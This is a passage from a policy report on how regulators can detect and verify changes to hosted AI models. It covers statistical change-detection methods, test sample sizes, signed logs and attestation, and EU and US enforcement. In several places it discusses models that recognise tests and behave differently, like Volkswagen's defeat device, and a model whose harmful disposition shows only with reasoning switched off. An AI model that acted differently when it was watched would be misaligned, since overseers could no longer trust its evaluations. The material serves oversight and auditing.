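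Remote fixes can also end an investigation. Tesla used one to correct a loss of power steering in about 376,000 cars, and NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 (Quartz, 2026). That fix may have been easier to confirm than the Autopilot and Waymo remedies because the fault was in the car's electronics. The Autopilot remedy had to change how drivers behave, and Waymo's had to work in traffic that its engineers could not fully anticipate.

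### Listing permitted changes to a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI developer could write a predetermined change control plan for some parts of its product. Suppose Birch, the invented AI developer, proposed the following plan to a regulator.

| Planned change | Test and limit | Suitable for a plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the filter that blocks help with cyberattacks | Blocks at least 98% of 2,000 new harmful requests and at most 1% of harmless ones | Yes |
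| Reword the system prompt's guidance on self-harm | Clinicians rate replies in 500 conversations as no worse than before | Probably |
| Let the model operate a customer's computer | No single limit covers what the model might do | No |
| Train the model further to make it generally more capable | Existing tests may miss new abilities | No |

The filter fits because it has one job and Birch can count its mistakes, as IMVARIA could with Fibresolve. But attackers, unlike lung disease, adapt to the software meant to detect them, so Birch would need to add new attacks to the test regularly. The regulator would have to allow this without reopening the whole plan.

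The last two changes matter most for safety, and they are the hardest to cover in a plan. Fibresolve's plan works because the software is used to answer one question, and surgical tissue can help show whether the answer was right. So IMVARIA could state in advance how much worse an update was allowed to perform. Birch could set limits for particular dangers, but it could not list everything a more capable model might do.

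Limiting the plan to severe risks, which are what Birch's model report covers, would shorten the list, but Birch would still have to predict how each change would affect those risks. Developers run a new assessment largely because they can't predict this reliably. Medical device companies have a far easier task, yet only about one AI device in twenty has a plan.

It is also unclear who should hold the plan. The FDA Group describes a petition asking the FDA whether a model that interprets both images and text is itself a medical device if its maker expects hospitals to train it further on their own data. If Birch sold such a model, every hospital could end up with a different version. Birch could not promise how accurate those versions would be, and a hospital might not know what Birch had changed in the underlying model. The AI Act's exemption for planned changes would have the same problem,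 and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description of a change must be.

### Approving the update process instead

The vehicle approach is easier to apply to AI, because an authority can examine how a company manages updates without knowing what the next one will be. At Birch, the authority would check whether the company records every version of the weights, system prompt, filters and tools, and whether someone outside the product team decides which changes need a new risk assessment. It could ask Birch to explain its decisions on twenty past updates chosen at random, and to show that it can restore an earlier version within an hour.

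This would fill a gap in the EU code, which does not require an authority to approve Birch's method for deciding which changes need a new assessment. An audit would not delay individual updates, so Birch could still repair a faulty filter quickly. But three years between audits is too long in an industry that can release several generations of models in that time. An annual audit would be more useful, with an extra one if the company reorganised the team that makes these decisions.

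Birch could also give each combination of weights, prompt, filters, tools and reasoning settings an identifier like the RXSWIN and include it with every answer. Customers and researchers would then know when they were no longer using the configuration in the safety report. Carmakers change the RXSWIN only if an update affects an approval, but that rule would be too narrow for AI, because small changes can have effects that the developer misses. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 would probably have looked irrelevant to safety. It would be better to change the identifier every time the configuration changes and to state separately which configuration the developer last assessed in full.

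Still, a good process doesn't guarantee a good decision. Regulation No. 156 works alongside dozens of technical regulations, and Dogwood has to return to the authority when an update affects one of its approvals. Birch has no approval to extend, only its own model report. An authority could confirm that Birch had followed its procedure and still have no agreed standard for judging the new model. Approving the process would therefore supplement the model report, and Birch would still have to assess the model itself before a major update.

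The American recalls suggest two further rules. A regulator that wants to check a fix should require the developer to keep the previous version available for testing. NHTSA could compare Tesla's old and new software, but once Birch replaces a hosted model, outsiders can no longer use the old one. The regulator should also ask who gets the fix and whether users can undo it. Some Tesla drivers could reverse part of theirs, and a correction to the system prompt of Birch's own app might never reach other companies' products.

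The identifier would also be harder to check than a carmaker's. Dogwood's software is in cars that an inspector can buy and take apart, but Birch's runs on its own servers, and Birch could change the model without changing the identifier.

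## What testing from outside can show about a changing model

An authority can test a hosted model without the developer's help by opening an account, sending requests and reading the answers, like any other customer. This is often enough to discover that a model has changed and to estimate how frequently it misbehaves, but rarely enough to establish what the developer changed.

### Names and snapshots

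An API request includes the name of the model that should answer it. Some names are aliases, which the developer points to whichever version it currently recommends. Others refer to a snapshot, a version the developer promises not to change, and often include its date. For example, OpenAI's API has offered a GPT-5 snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and APIs of nine developers. All nine offered names for particular versions, but only two published a list of the snapshots behind their aliases. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a test result for "deepseek-chat" is hard to interpret without the date of the test.

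A snapshot name is better evidence, but the developer assigns it, and none of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model behind the name was the one in the safety report. Often the report didn't use the snapshot name at all. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gave results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", and readers could not tell which dated snapshot had produced them. Anthropic came closest by stating that it had tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, though some of its scores for dangerous capabilities were the highest from several internal versions.

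Developers can also change the software around a snapshot without changing its weights. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a hosted model whose answers drifted while its name stayed the same. One of the biases the researchers measured halved, while a related one did not change. They point to a change in when the model reasoned before answering, and conclude that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". The same model name can also refer to different systems at different companies. By default, Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models that customers who buy directly from OpenAI don't get.

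### Comparing answers

To check for a suspected update, a tester has to ask the model the same question many times before and after it, then work out whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. One answer from each date is not enough, because a model's wording is usually partly random and can vary even when the model hasn't changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a practical way to do this. The tester sends 20 to 25 prompts, about ten times each, to a reference copy of the model and to the service under test. Software then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and records how much of the text matches. If *a* is the average match between two reference answers, *b* the average between two answers from the service, and *c* the average between one of each, the distance between the models is

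a + b − 2c

For identical models, the three averages should be about equal, so the distance should be near zero. If instead *a* is 0.30, *b* is 0.34 and *c* is 0.25, the distance is 0.14. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 0.14 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ.

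Gao and colleagues applied the method to 31 services, run by nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The output of eleven services differed from that of the weights Meta had published, and some were as far from the original as a different model would have been. This distance measures how much the text differs but not how much worse it is. On a coding task, it explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services.

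Llama's weights are public, so the researchers could run their own reference copy. An authority testing the model of Birch, the invented developer, would have to use answers it collected itself, starting on launch day, as its reference. If it waited until the first complaint, the version described in the safety report might already be gone.

Before a model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it might use, and some APIs report the highest few along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared each day's averages with the next day's. In laboratory tests, the method could detect one extra step of training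 on a single example.

Researchers monitored 189 services from ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the companies they contacted confirmed a change. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one of those said it made changes regularly. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, reported probabilities, and a company can stop reporting them at any time.

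A newer method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text a model returns. It searches for "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. With randomness set to its minimum, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but a border input sometimes produces one of the two and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break this near-tie.

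Suppose a tester has five border inputs, each of which gives "Yes" half the time and "The" the other half, and sends each one three times. If the model has not changed, the probability of getting the same token all three times is 1 in 4 for one input and about 1 in 1,000 for all five. So if all five ties between the two tokens seem to have disappeared, chance is a poor explanation.

The researchers found border inputs on about three quarters of 131 commercial services. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another with twice as many parameters.

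Both methods are so sensitive that new computer hardware can trigger them, and neither can identify the cause of a change. An authority could use them to check a developer's list of updates. If Birch reported updates on 7 June and 5 July and the authority detected a change on 20 June, it could ask Birch about that day.

### Changes that affect only some answers

A developer may change the model for only some requests, deliberately or by mistake. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made some of Claude's responses worse for weeks before the company noticed, even though the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

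In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues studied companies that secretly use a cheaper model to answer some of their customers. Model Equality Testing became less able to detect substitution as the share of substituted answers fell. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing when the substitute was a compressed version of the same model. Asking the model to identify itself did not help either, because models could rarely state correctly what size they were or whether they had been compressed.

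*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for whether some of a model's answers come from a substitute. The tester uses a genuine copy of the model to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest company's settings, such as more randomness, shift the scores of all the answers together, while a substitute model produces a few outliers. The test corrects for the general shift and then counts the outliers. It usually detected a substitute that supplied a tenth of the answers. Under the same conditions, neither Model Equality Testing nor the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected the substitute at all. But in one case the new test almost always missed an earlier release of the same model, even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers.

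| Method | What the tester needs | Services tested | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, and a reference copy or earlier answers | 31 | Median 77% chance of detecting an altered model, with 5% false alarms | Under $1 per audit |
| Log probability tracking | Token probabilities | 189 | 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
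| Border inputs | Text | 53 | 0.90 on the same scale | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
| *API-TAIL* | Text, and the model's weights | 26 honest services | At most 6.9% false alarms; at least a 69% chance of detecting 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings | Under $0.16 for 200 requests, plus computing |

The yearly costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. At these costs, a small regulator could afford to monitor every major model. The last method is the most useful for detecting partial changes, but an authority could use it on Birch's model only if Birch handed over the weights.

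Whether an alert is a false alarm depends on what the tester is looking for. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a test that flagged 78% of replaced models and only 8% of small changes in randomness. It also flagged 61% of switches between minimum and high reasoning effort within the same model. A customer worried about fraud would count the reasoning-effort alerts as errors, but a safety regulator might want to know about every one because more reasoning can reveal dangerous abilities.

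A model may have changed even if a test detects nothing. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing on three unofficial resellers of well-known models. It warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

### Changed behaviour and changed ability

A model's answers can change without the model becoming better or worse. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that GPT-4 had gone from nearly always right to nearly always wrong when asked whether a number was prime. News outlets reported that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

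But all 500 numbers in the test were prime, as TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023) explains. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tried composite numbers too, and the decline disappeared. The March version had almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Slightly simplified, the scores were:

| Version | 500 primes | 500 composites | All 1,000 |
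|---|---|---|---|
| March, always answers "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| June, always answers "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Neither version could do the task, so GPT-4 had no ability to lose. Only its habit of guessing had changed.

The study also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. According to *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, the researchers checked only whether the code ran, not whether it did what it should. The June version had begun putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running if pasted in directly.

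Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that users now needed slightly different prompts to get the same results. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou agreed that it was "very difficult to say" whether the models had got better or worse. Still, a company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have had a problem in June. The developer Willison (2023) doubted that the model had got worse, but suggested that the lack of release notes might be the most important issue.

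*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring changed behaviour, or drift, as the share of requests for which two versions of a model choose a different type of response, such as refusing instead of answering. If an update changes the type of response to 30 of 1,000 requests, the drift is 3%. Someone has to read those 30 cases to find out whether the update helped. The measure misses changes within a category, so a model that still answers every medical question but now answers wrongly has a drift of zero.

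The distinction between behaviour and ability matters more in safety tests than in tests on prime numbers. Suppose Birch's model used to answer 40 of 1,000 questions about growing a dangerous virus and answers none after an update. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may have learned to refuse questions worded in that way, in which case someone who rephrases them might still get help. An authority should therefore vary the wording and the settings before it accepts that the danger has gone.

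A model's settings can almost completely hide a change in its behavior. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then tested whether it would decline money, access or influence that its task didn't require. When three quarters of the training examples were harmful and the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often. A regulator that tested the model only with reasoning on, the default setting, would have found nothing wrong.

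### How many tests are enough?

Kaplan began by testing each version twice. Two samples from the same unchanged model typically differed by about 3 percentage points on one set of 180 questions. The smallest change that the tests could reliably detect ranged from about 3 to 23 points, depending on the model and the subject. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

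Failures that matter for safety are often much rarer than 3%. If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.0998%, or about 1 in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

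A limit of 0.1% is reassuring if a failure means a rude reply, but it allows 1,000 failures a day if customers send a million requests of the kind tested. To bring the limit down to one in a million, an authority would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

Comparing two versions is harder, because both estimates are uncertain. For a test at the 5% significance level to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. The number of trials for each version is then

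n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For failure rates of 1% and 2%, this is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300.

| Failure rate before and after the update | Trials needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | About 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | About 235,000 |

In every row the model has become twice as likely to fail, but when the failure rates are ten times lower, testing requires about ten times as many trials.

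If Birch updated its model every week, an authority watching for a rise from 1% to 2% would need about 120,000 trials a year for each type of failure. Judging the answers would be harder than sending the requests. An expert who spent five minutes on each answer would need 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks, for one weekly update. Another AI model could judge the answers, but it would also make mistakes. When Kaplan's automatic scorer judged the same 600 replies twice, its verdicts differed on 1.5% of them, more than the one-point rise the authority would be looking for.

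Weekly testing at a 5% significance level would also produce two or three false alarms a year for each type of failure, even if nothing ever changed. With an 80% chance of detection, the authority would miss one in five real doublings.

All these figures assume independent trials. Suppose the 3,000 trials were 100 rewordings of each of 30 questions, and the answers to rewordings of the same question had a correlation of 0.2. By a standard correction, the 3,000 trials would provide about as much information as 144 independent ones. The upper limit would then be about 2%, twenty times the figure calculated for independent trials.

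Even if testers could afford a large random sample of requests, it could mislead them about the rarest and most severe harms, because people who want help with an attack don't send random requests. They try many wordings until one works, then reuse it and share it. A filter could stop 2,999 of 3,000 harmful requests and still be useless against someone who had found the one that gets through. For these harms, deliberate attempts to break the safeguards are more informative than a large random sample.

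Tests of ability also need fewer trials. About 200 attempts per version are enough to detect that a model's success rate at a difficult laboratory task has risen from 10% to 20%. These tests may be the best use of a small testing budget, because an authority can learn that a model has become more capable before anyone uses the new ability to cause harm.

### Safety claims with an expiry date

Even an accurate failure rate goes out of date when the model stays the same, because people find new attacks and new uses for it. *Conformance as a Distribution* proposes that every safety claim should state its confidence level and when it expires. The claim should also specify the exact configuration, the mix of tasks, the highest acceptable failure rate, and a fallback, such as human staff, for when the claim ends. The paper sets the expiry as a number of completed tasks, but a regulator could use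 a calendar date. The claim would end early if monitoring raised an alarm or the company changed the configuration.

Birch might claim, with 95% confidence, that its filter lets through fewer than 0.1% of a defined set of harmful requests, and that this holds until 31 August 2027. It could support the claim with 3,000 tests and no failures, but a single failure would leave the claim unsupported. A filter with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the claimed limit, would still have a 26% chance of failing at least once. With about 4,750 tests, Birch could allow one failure, and the same filter's chance of falling short would drop to about 8%.

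The proposal depends on the company honestly describing the tasks its system handles. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1% of ordinary questions and 20% of medical ones, and a tenth of its real questions are medical, so it fails 2.9% of the time overall. If the company declares that only 2% of questions are medical, the tests will give a failure rate of about 1.4%. The paper proposes fining companies based on how far the declared mix was from the real one. In its simulations, systems that should have failed obtained certificates 46% of the time without a fine and 0.2% of the time with a large one. But calculating the fine requires seeing the real requests, which a tester with a customer's access cannot do.

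An average failure rate can also hide a much higher rate in a small group. In another simulation, a system failed 2% of the time for 99% of users and 15% of the time for the remaining 1%. The system had an 85% chance of passing an audit of 400 tests with a 5% limit on the failure rate. Checking the smaller group properly would take 31,200 tests if the auditor sampled users at random, because only about one in a hundred would belong to the group. An auditor who could pick out the group's requests would need only 312.

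Frequent updates cause the most trouble because each new audit gives an unsafe version another chance to pass by luck. In the paper's simulations of 24 successive audits, where some versions were exactly at the limit, 23% of the series included at least one certificate that the company should not have received. A company that updates weekly would reach 24 audits in under six months. Each update would also end the company's existing claims before their expiry date.

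Expiry dates therefore suit models that stay the same for months, or parts of a product that change less often than the rest. All the paper's evidence comes from simulations, so nobody knows how the full scheme would work with a real company. But Birch could use the two simplest parts without the rest, by printing a confidence level and an end date beside each result in its next safety report. Readers would then know how much they could conclude from each result.

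### Volkswagen's emissions software

These calculations are also valid only if a product behaves the same way during a test as it does in use. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. The test took place in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. The software detected it from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. It turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

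In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions in ordinary driving, using portable equipment in three cars. Two were Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

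The road tests revealed the excess emissions but not their cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars on the road and found only a limited improvement. In September 2015, sixteen months after the researchers published their results, Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat emissions tests. By then, regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

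AI models also sometimes recognise that someone is testing them, and may then behave differently. The closest equivalent of a road test would use real requests. *Conformance as a Distribution* proposes that an auditor choose at random which future requests to examine, and publish the choice in encrypted form so that nobody could read it at the time or alter it later. Since the chosen requests would be ordinary, the system would have no way to treat them differently.

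The paper calculates how much this could matter for a system that fails 6% of the time, above the limit of 5%. An audit of 400 hidden requests would wrongly certify it 0.2% of the time. If the system recognised every test and failed 60% less often during tests, an ordinary audit would certify it 74% of the time.

A hidden audit requires access to customers' conversations, which the developer holds. Without that access, an authority can still make its tests hard to recognise by using accounts that don't identify it, copying the style of real requests, and spreading the tests over several weeks. This also makes it harder for the developer to give the authority better service than everyone else.

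Independent testers of AI models may be less free than the West Virginia researchers, who didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms of service that restricted benchmarking, or that banned competing uses broadly enough to discourage it. They recommend legal protection for people who test models in good faith and in the public interest. Without that protection, a university could lose its account halfway through a study, though a regulator with statutory powers could manage without it.

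## What inspectors can check inside a company, and what incident reports add

Suppose the AI Office's automatic test detects a change in Birch's model on 20 June 2027, between the updates Birch reported on 7 June and 5 July. More outside testing could show how the answers differ, but the Office would have to look inside the company to learn what Birch changed and whether anyone checked the result. It has five main tools for this, and each depends less on Birch's honesty than the one before.

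### One unexplained update

The simplest tool is the change log, a record of what engineers altered, when, why and with whose approval. According to Birch's entry for 20 June, an engineer replaced the model's weights with a compressed copy, which stores each number less precisely and so needs less memory. Birch's test records show that staff gave the copy 2,000 coding and writing questions, found no loss of quality and decided it needed no new risk assessment. Nobody tested whether it still refused harmful requests. This probably answers the Office's question, but Birch could have written the log entry on 21 June, after the Office called.

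A cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from a file, gives firmer evidence about the files themselves. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing a single number in the weights gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. Birch can give the Office the hash without revealing the weights. If Birch included the hash of the assessed weights in its June model report, an inspector can recalculate it from the stored file and confirm that the two match. A computer that hashes one gigabyte a second would take about 33 minutes for a model with a trillion parameters, which fills two terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

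The compressed copy has a different hash, so it is a different file. An inspector can't tell from the hash how much the file has changed, because a harmless change of format alters the hash as completely as months of retraining. Developers often convert weights before putting them on their servers, so Birch should record a hash for every converted copy and keep the conversion software. An inspector could then repeat the conversion and check whether it produces the same file. Birch would also need separate hashes for the system prompt, filters and tools.

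To find out where Birch used each file, the inspector needs a deployment log, in which the servers record what they loaded and when. Each entry is digitally signed with a secret key, so anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes. If each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, Birch cannot delete an entry from the middle without detection. Birch could still use its key to rewrite the whole log, unless it sends the latest hash to the Office every day. Birch's log shows that the compressed copy reached 40% of its servers on 20 June and all of them by 22 June.

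A signature protects an entry from later changes, but the entry may have been false from the start. Birch could program a server to record the old file's hash while it loaded the new file. Attestation by secure hardware is meant to rule this out. It relies on a secret key that the chip maker builds into the processor, and works roughly like this:

1. The Office's computer sends the server a random number, so that Birch cannot replay an old answer.
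2. The processor calculates a hash of the software it has started, and signs that hash together with the random number.
3. The Office checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and compares the hash with that of software it has already examined.
4. That software hashes the weights before loading them and reports the result. It also holds the key to the encrypted connection, so the Office knows that the answers it receives come from that machine.

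With attestation, the Office would have learned on 20 June, without using statistics, that its requests were being handled by a different file. But attestation covers only the machines the Office reaches, so Birch could keep a few attested servers for the Office and use ordinary ones for everyone else. One remedy is for customers' software to refuse any server that fails to attest. Apple designed its Private Cloud Compute service this way in 2024, and iPhones send requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

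The Office still doesn't know whether the compression mattered, so it reruns Birch's evaluations on both stored versions. Out of 3,000 harmful requests, the original answers 12 (0.4%) and the compressed copy answers 30 (1%). Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. The inspector has to use the same prompt, filters and settings as Birch did. Some tests still can't be repeated exactly, because a model that searches the web will find different pages a month later.

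Rerunning tests also requires Birch to have kept the old weights. The EU code requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of a model for ten years, but inspectors can't run tests on a description. Storing two terabytes of weights costs about $50 a month at ordinary cloud prices, so expense is a weak reason to delete them. Security is a better reason, since each extra copy is another that someone could steal.

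Inspectors can use hashes, logs and attestation to establish which file Birch assessed, which file it ran and when. These records do not show whether either file is safe, since a server running a dangerous model can still produce a valid attestation. Even the rerun covers only the requests the inspectors chose. Inspectors could use these tools to detect a substitution like PIP's, but not a mistaken assumption like Boeing's about how pilots would react.

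### The cost and maturity of attestation

Attestation is usually part of confidential computing, in which the hardware also encrypts a program's data while the program runs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek et al., 2025) measured how much this slows language models. On Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, models produced 4 to 8% less output per second in confidential mode, and the loss shrank as the workload grew. On ordinary processors the loss was under 10%.

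If Birch spends $200 million a year on running its model, a 6% loss means buying about $13 million of extra computing. Birch could afford this, but hashes and signed logs would cost far less. The largest models are also harder to protect than the models in the study because they run across many chips at once, and a developer that uses several makers' chips needs a scheme that works on each.

The hardware's security is less mature than its speed. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. They spent less than $1,000 building a device that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory, and used it to extract secret attestation keys from Intel and AMD machines. The keys also let them undermine Nvidia's attestation. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which chip makers generally don't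 promise to protect against. A hospital that rents servers from a cloud company it trusts can tolerate this weakness, but it is serious when the company under inspection owns the building and so has that access.

A regulator could respond with sealed cabinets and cameras, but those need inspectors on site. Attestation may be more useful when the auditor and developer are wary of each other. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that runs a safety benchmark inside secure hardware. The auditor never sees the model's weights, the developer never sees the questions, and both can check the result. Schnabl's team demonstrated it on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights are public, so a company with secret weights and a reason to cheat would be a harder test.

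For now, hashes and signed logs are the better choice. Most unreported changes are probably mistakes or hasty decisions, like Birch's compression, and a company that isn't trying to deceive anyone has no reason to forge its log.

### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission exercises its enforcement powers through the AI Office. Four articles of the AI Act matter most here:

- **Article 91** lets it request documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
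- **Article 92** lets it evaluate a model, if the information was insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, "including source code".
- **Article 93** lets it request that a developer comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Article 101** sets the fines, which can also apply to a company that refuses access or gives misleading answers.

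The Office could use Article 91 to obtain Birch's change log, hashes and test results, and Article 92 to rerun the tests. Attestation would be harder, because a company that never installed the hardware has no attestations to hand over, and none of these articles clearly lets the Office order installation as a routine measure. They don't mention unannounced visits either.

In practice, the Office starts with technical discussions with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these its "first tool of choice" and says formal powers are for cases in which discussions are not enough. The Office's small staff may partly explain this restraint.

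The Office made its first formal requests in August 2026, as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with those evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can issue a second request and fine the company if it ignores that one too.

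Virkkunen did not name the companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, after AI agents from both had hacked into outside organisations. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office had found these insufficient. This supports the case for formal powers, since a company can choose what to leave out when it answers an informal question.

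The subjects Virkkunen described concern how companies manage risk, so the Office would not learn from them whether European customers are using the model described in the model report. It could ask about this in one extra question, by requesting the hash of every version a company has served since its last report.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission had not publicly linked a recall to particular incidents before.

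### Illinois, California and Britain

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's will require outside checks, with an independent audit of large developers every year from 2028. An auditor could compare the signed log with the published reports and choose updates to examine more closely, such as Birch's compression. But because the audits follow a fixed schedule, Birch might have replaced the copy several times before the visit.

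California has no comparable check. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The attorney general can subpoena records only as part of an investigation, as happened to OpenAI in September. No Californian official can routinely ask Birch for a hash, a log or access to its model. SB 53 does protect certain employees who report dangers, and an engineer who knew that nobody had tested the compressed copy's refusals might be the state's best source.

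Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law more favourably in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that it relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and "empowers government bodies to verify" their claims. They see this as a way to avoid the risks of entrenching bad policy by regulating too early and leaving people unprotected by regulating too late. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state agency that receives the incident reports.

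The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also say California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 already gives officials material they can verify, such as incident reports and confidential summaries, but little means of verifying it, so the state still has to build most of its capacity to do so.

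*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two California laws on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors whom companies may choose to hire. An audit can count in a company's favour in court, but it doesn't settle the case. AB 1405 sets up a mandatory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend policies by 16 November on mandatory verification, auditors embedded in companies and emergency shutdown.

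Britain's AI Security Institute has more experience of testing frontier models than most regulators, but it has no right to access them. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Neither company had confirmed the report to Kelly. Even a delay of a few weeks would mean that the institute's voluntary access depends on the US government as well as on the companies.

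### Incident reports and their deadlines

Inspections have to be either scheduled or prompted by a suspicion. Incident reports can give a regulator reason to suspect a problem, and they describe what a model did in actual use rather than what its developer expected.

| | EU code of practice | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
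| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if the incident qualifies | 72 hours, if the incident qualifies |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above | As above |
| Death | 10 days | As above | As above |
| Other serious harm, for example to health or property | 15 days | As above | As above |
| In force | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

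*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the reporting periods for California and New York. California also requires a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU code, a developer must follow its first report with updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then submit a final report within 60 days.

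The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline, though New York's deadline looks the strictest for most incidents. California's "critical safety incidents" are mostly cases in which someone has been killed or injured, or a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but this does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. That term covers more kinds of harm but leaves room for argument over how serious an incident must be.

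### The Hugging Face incident

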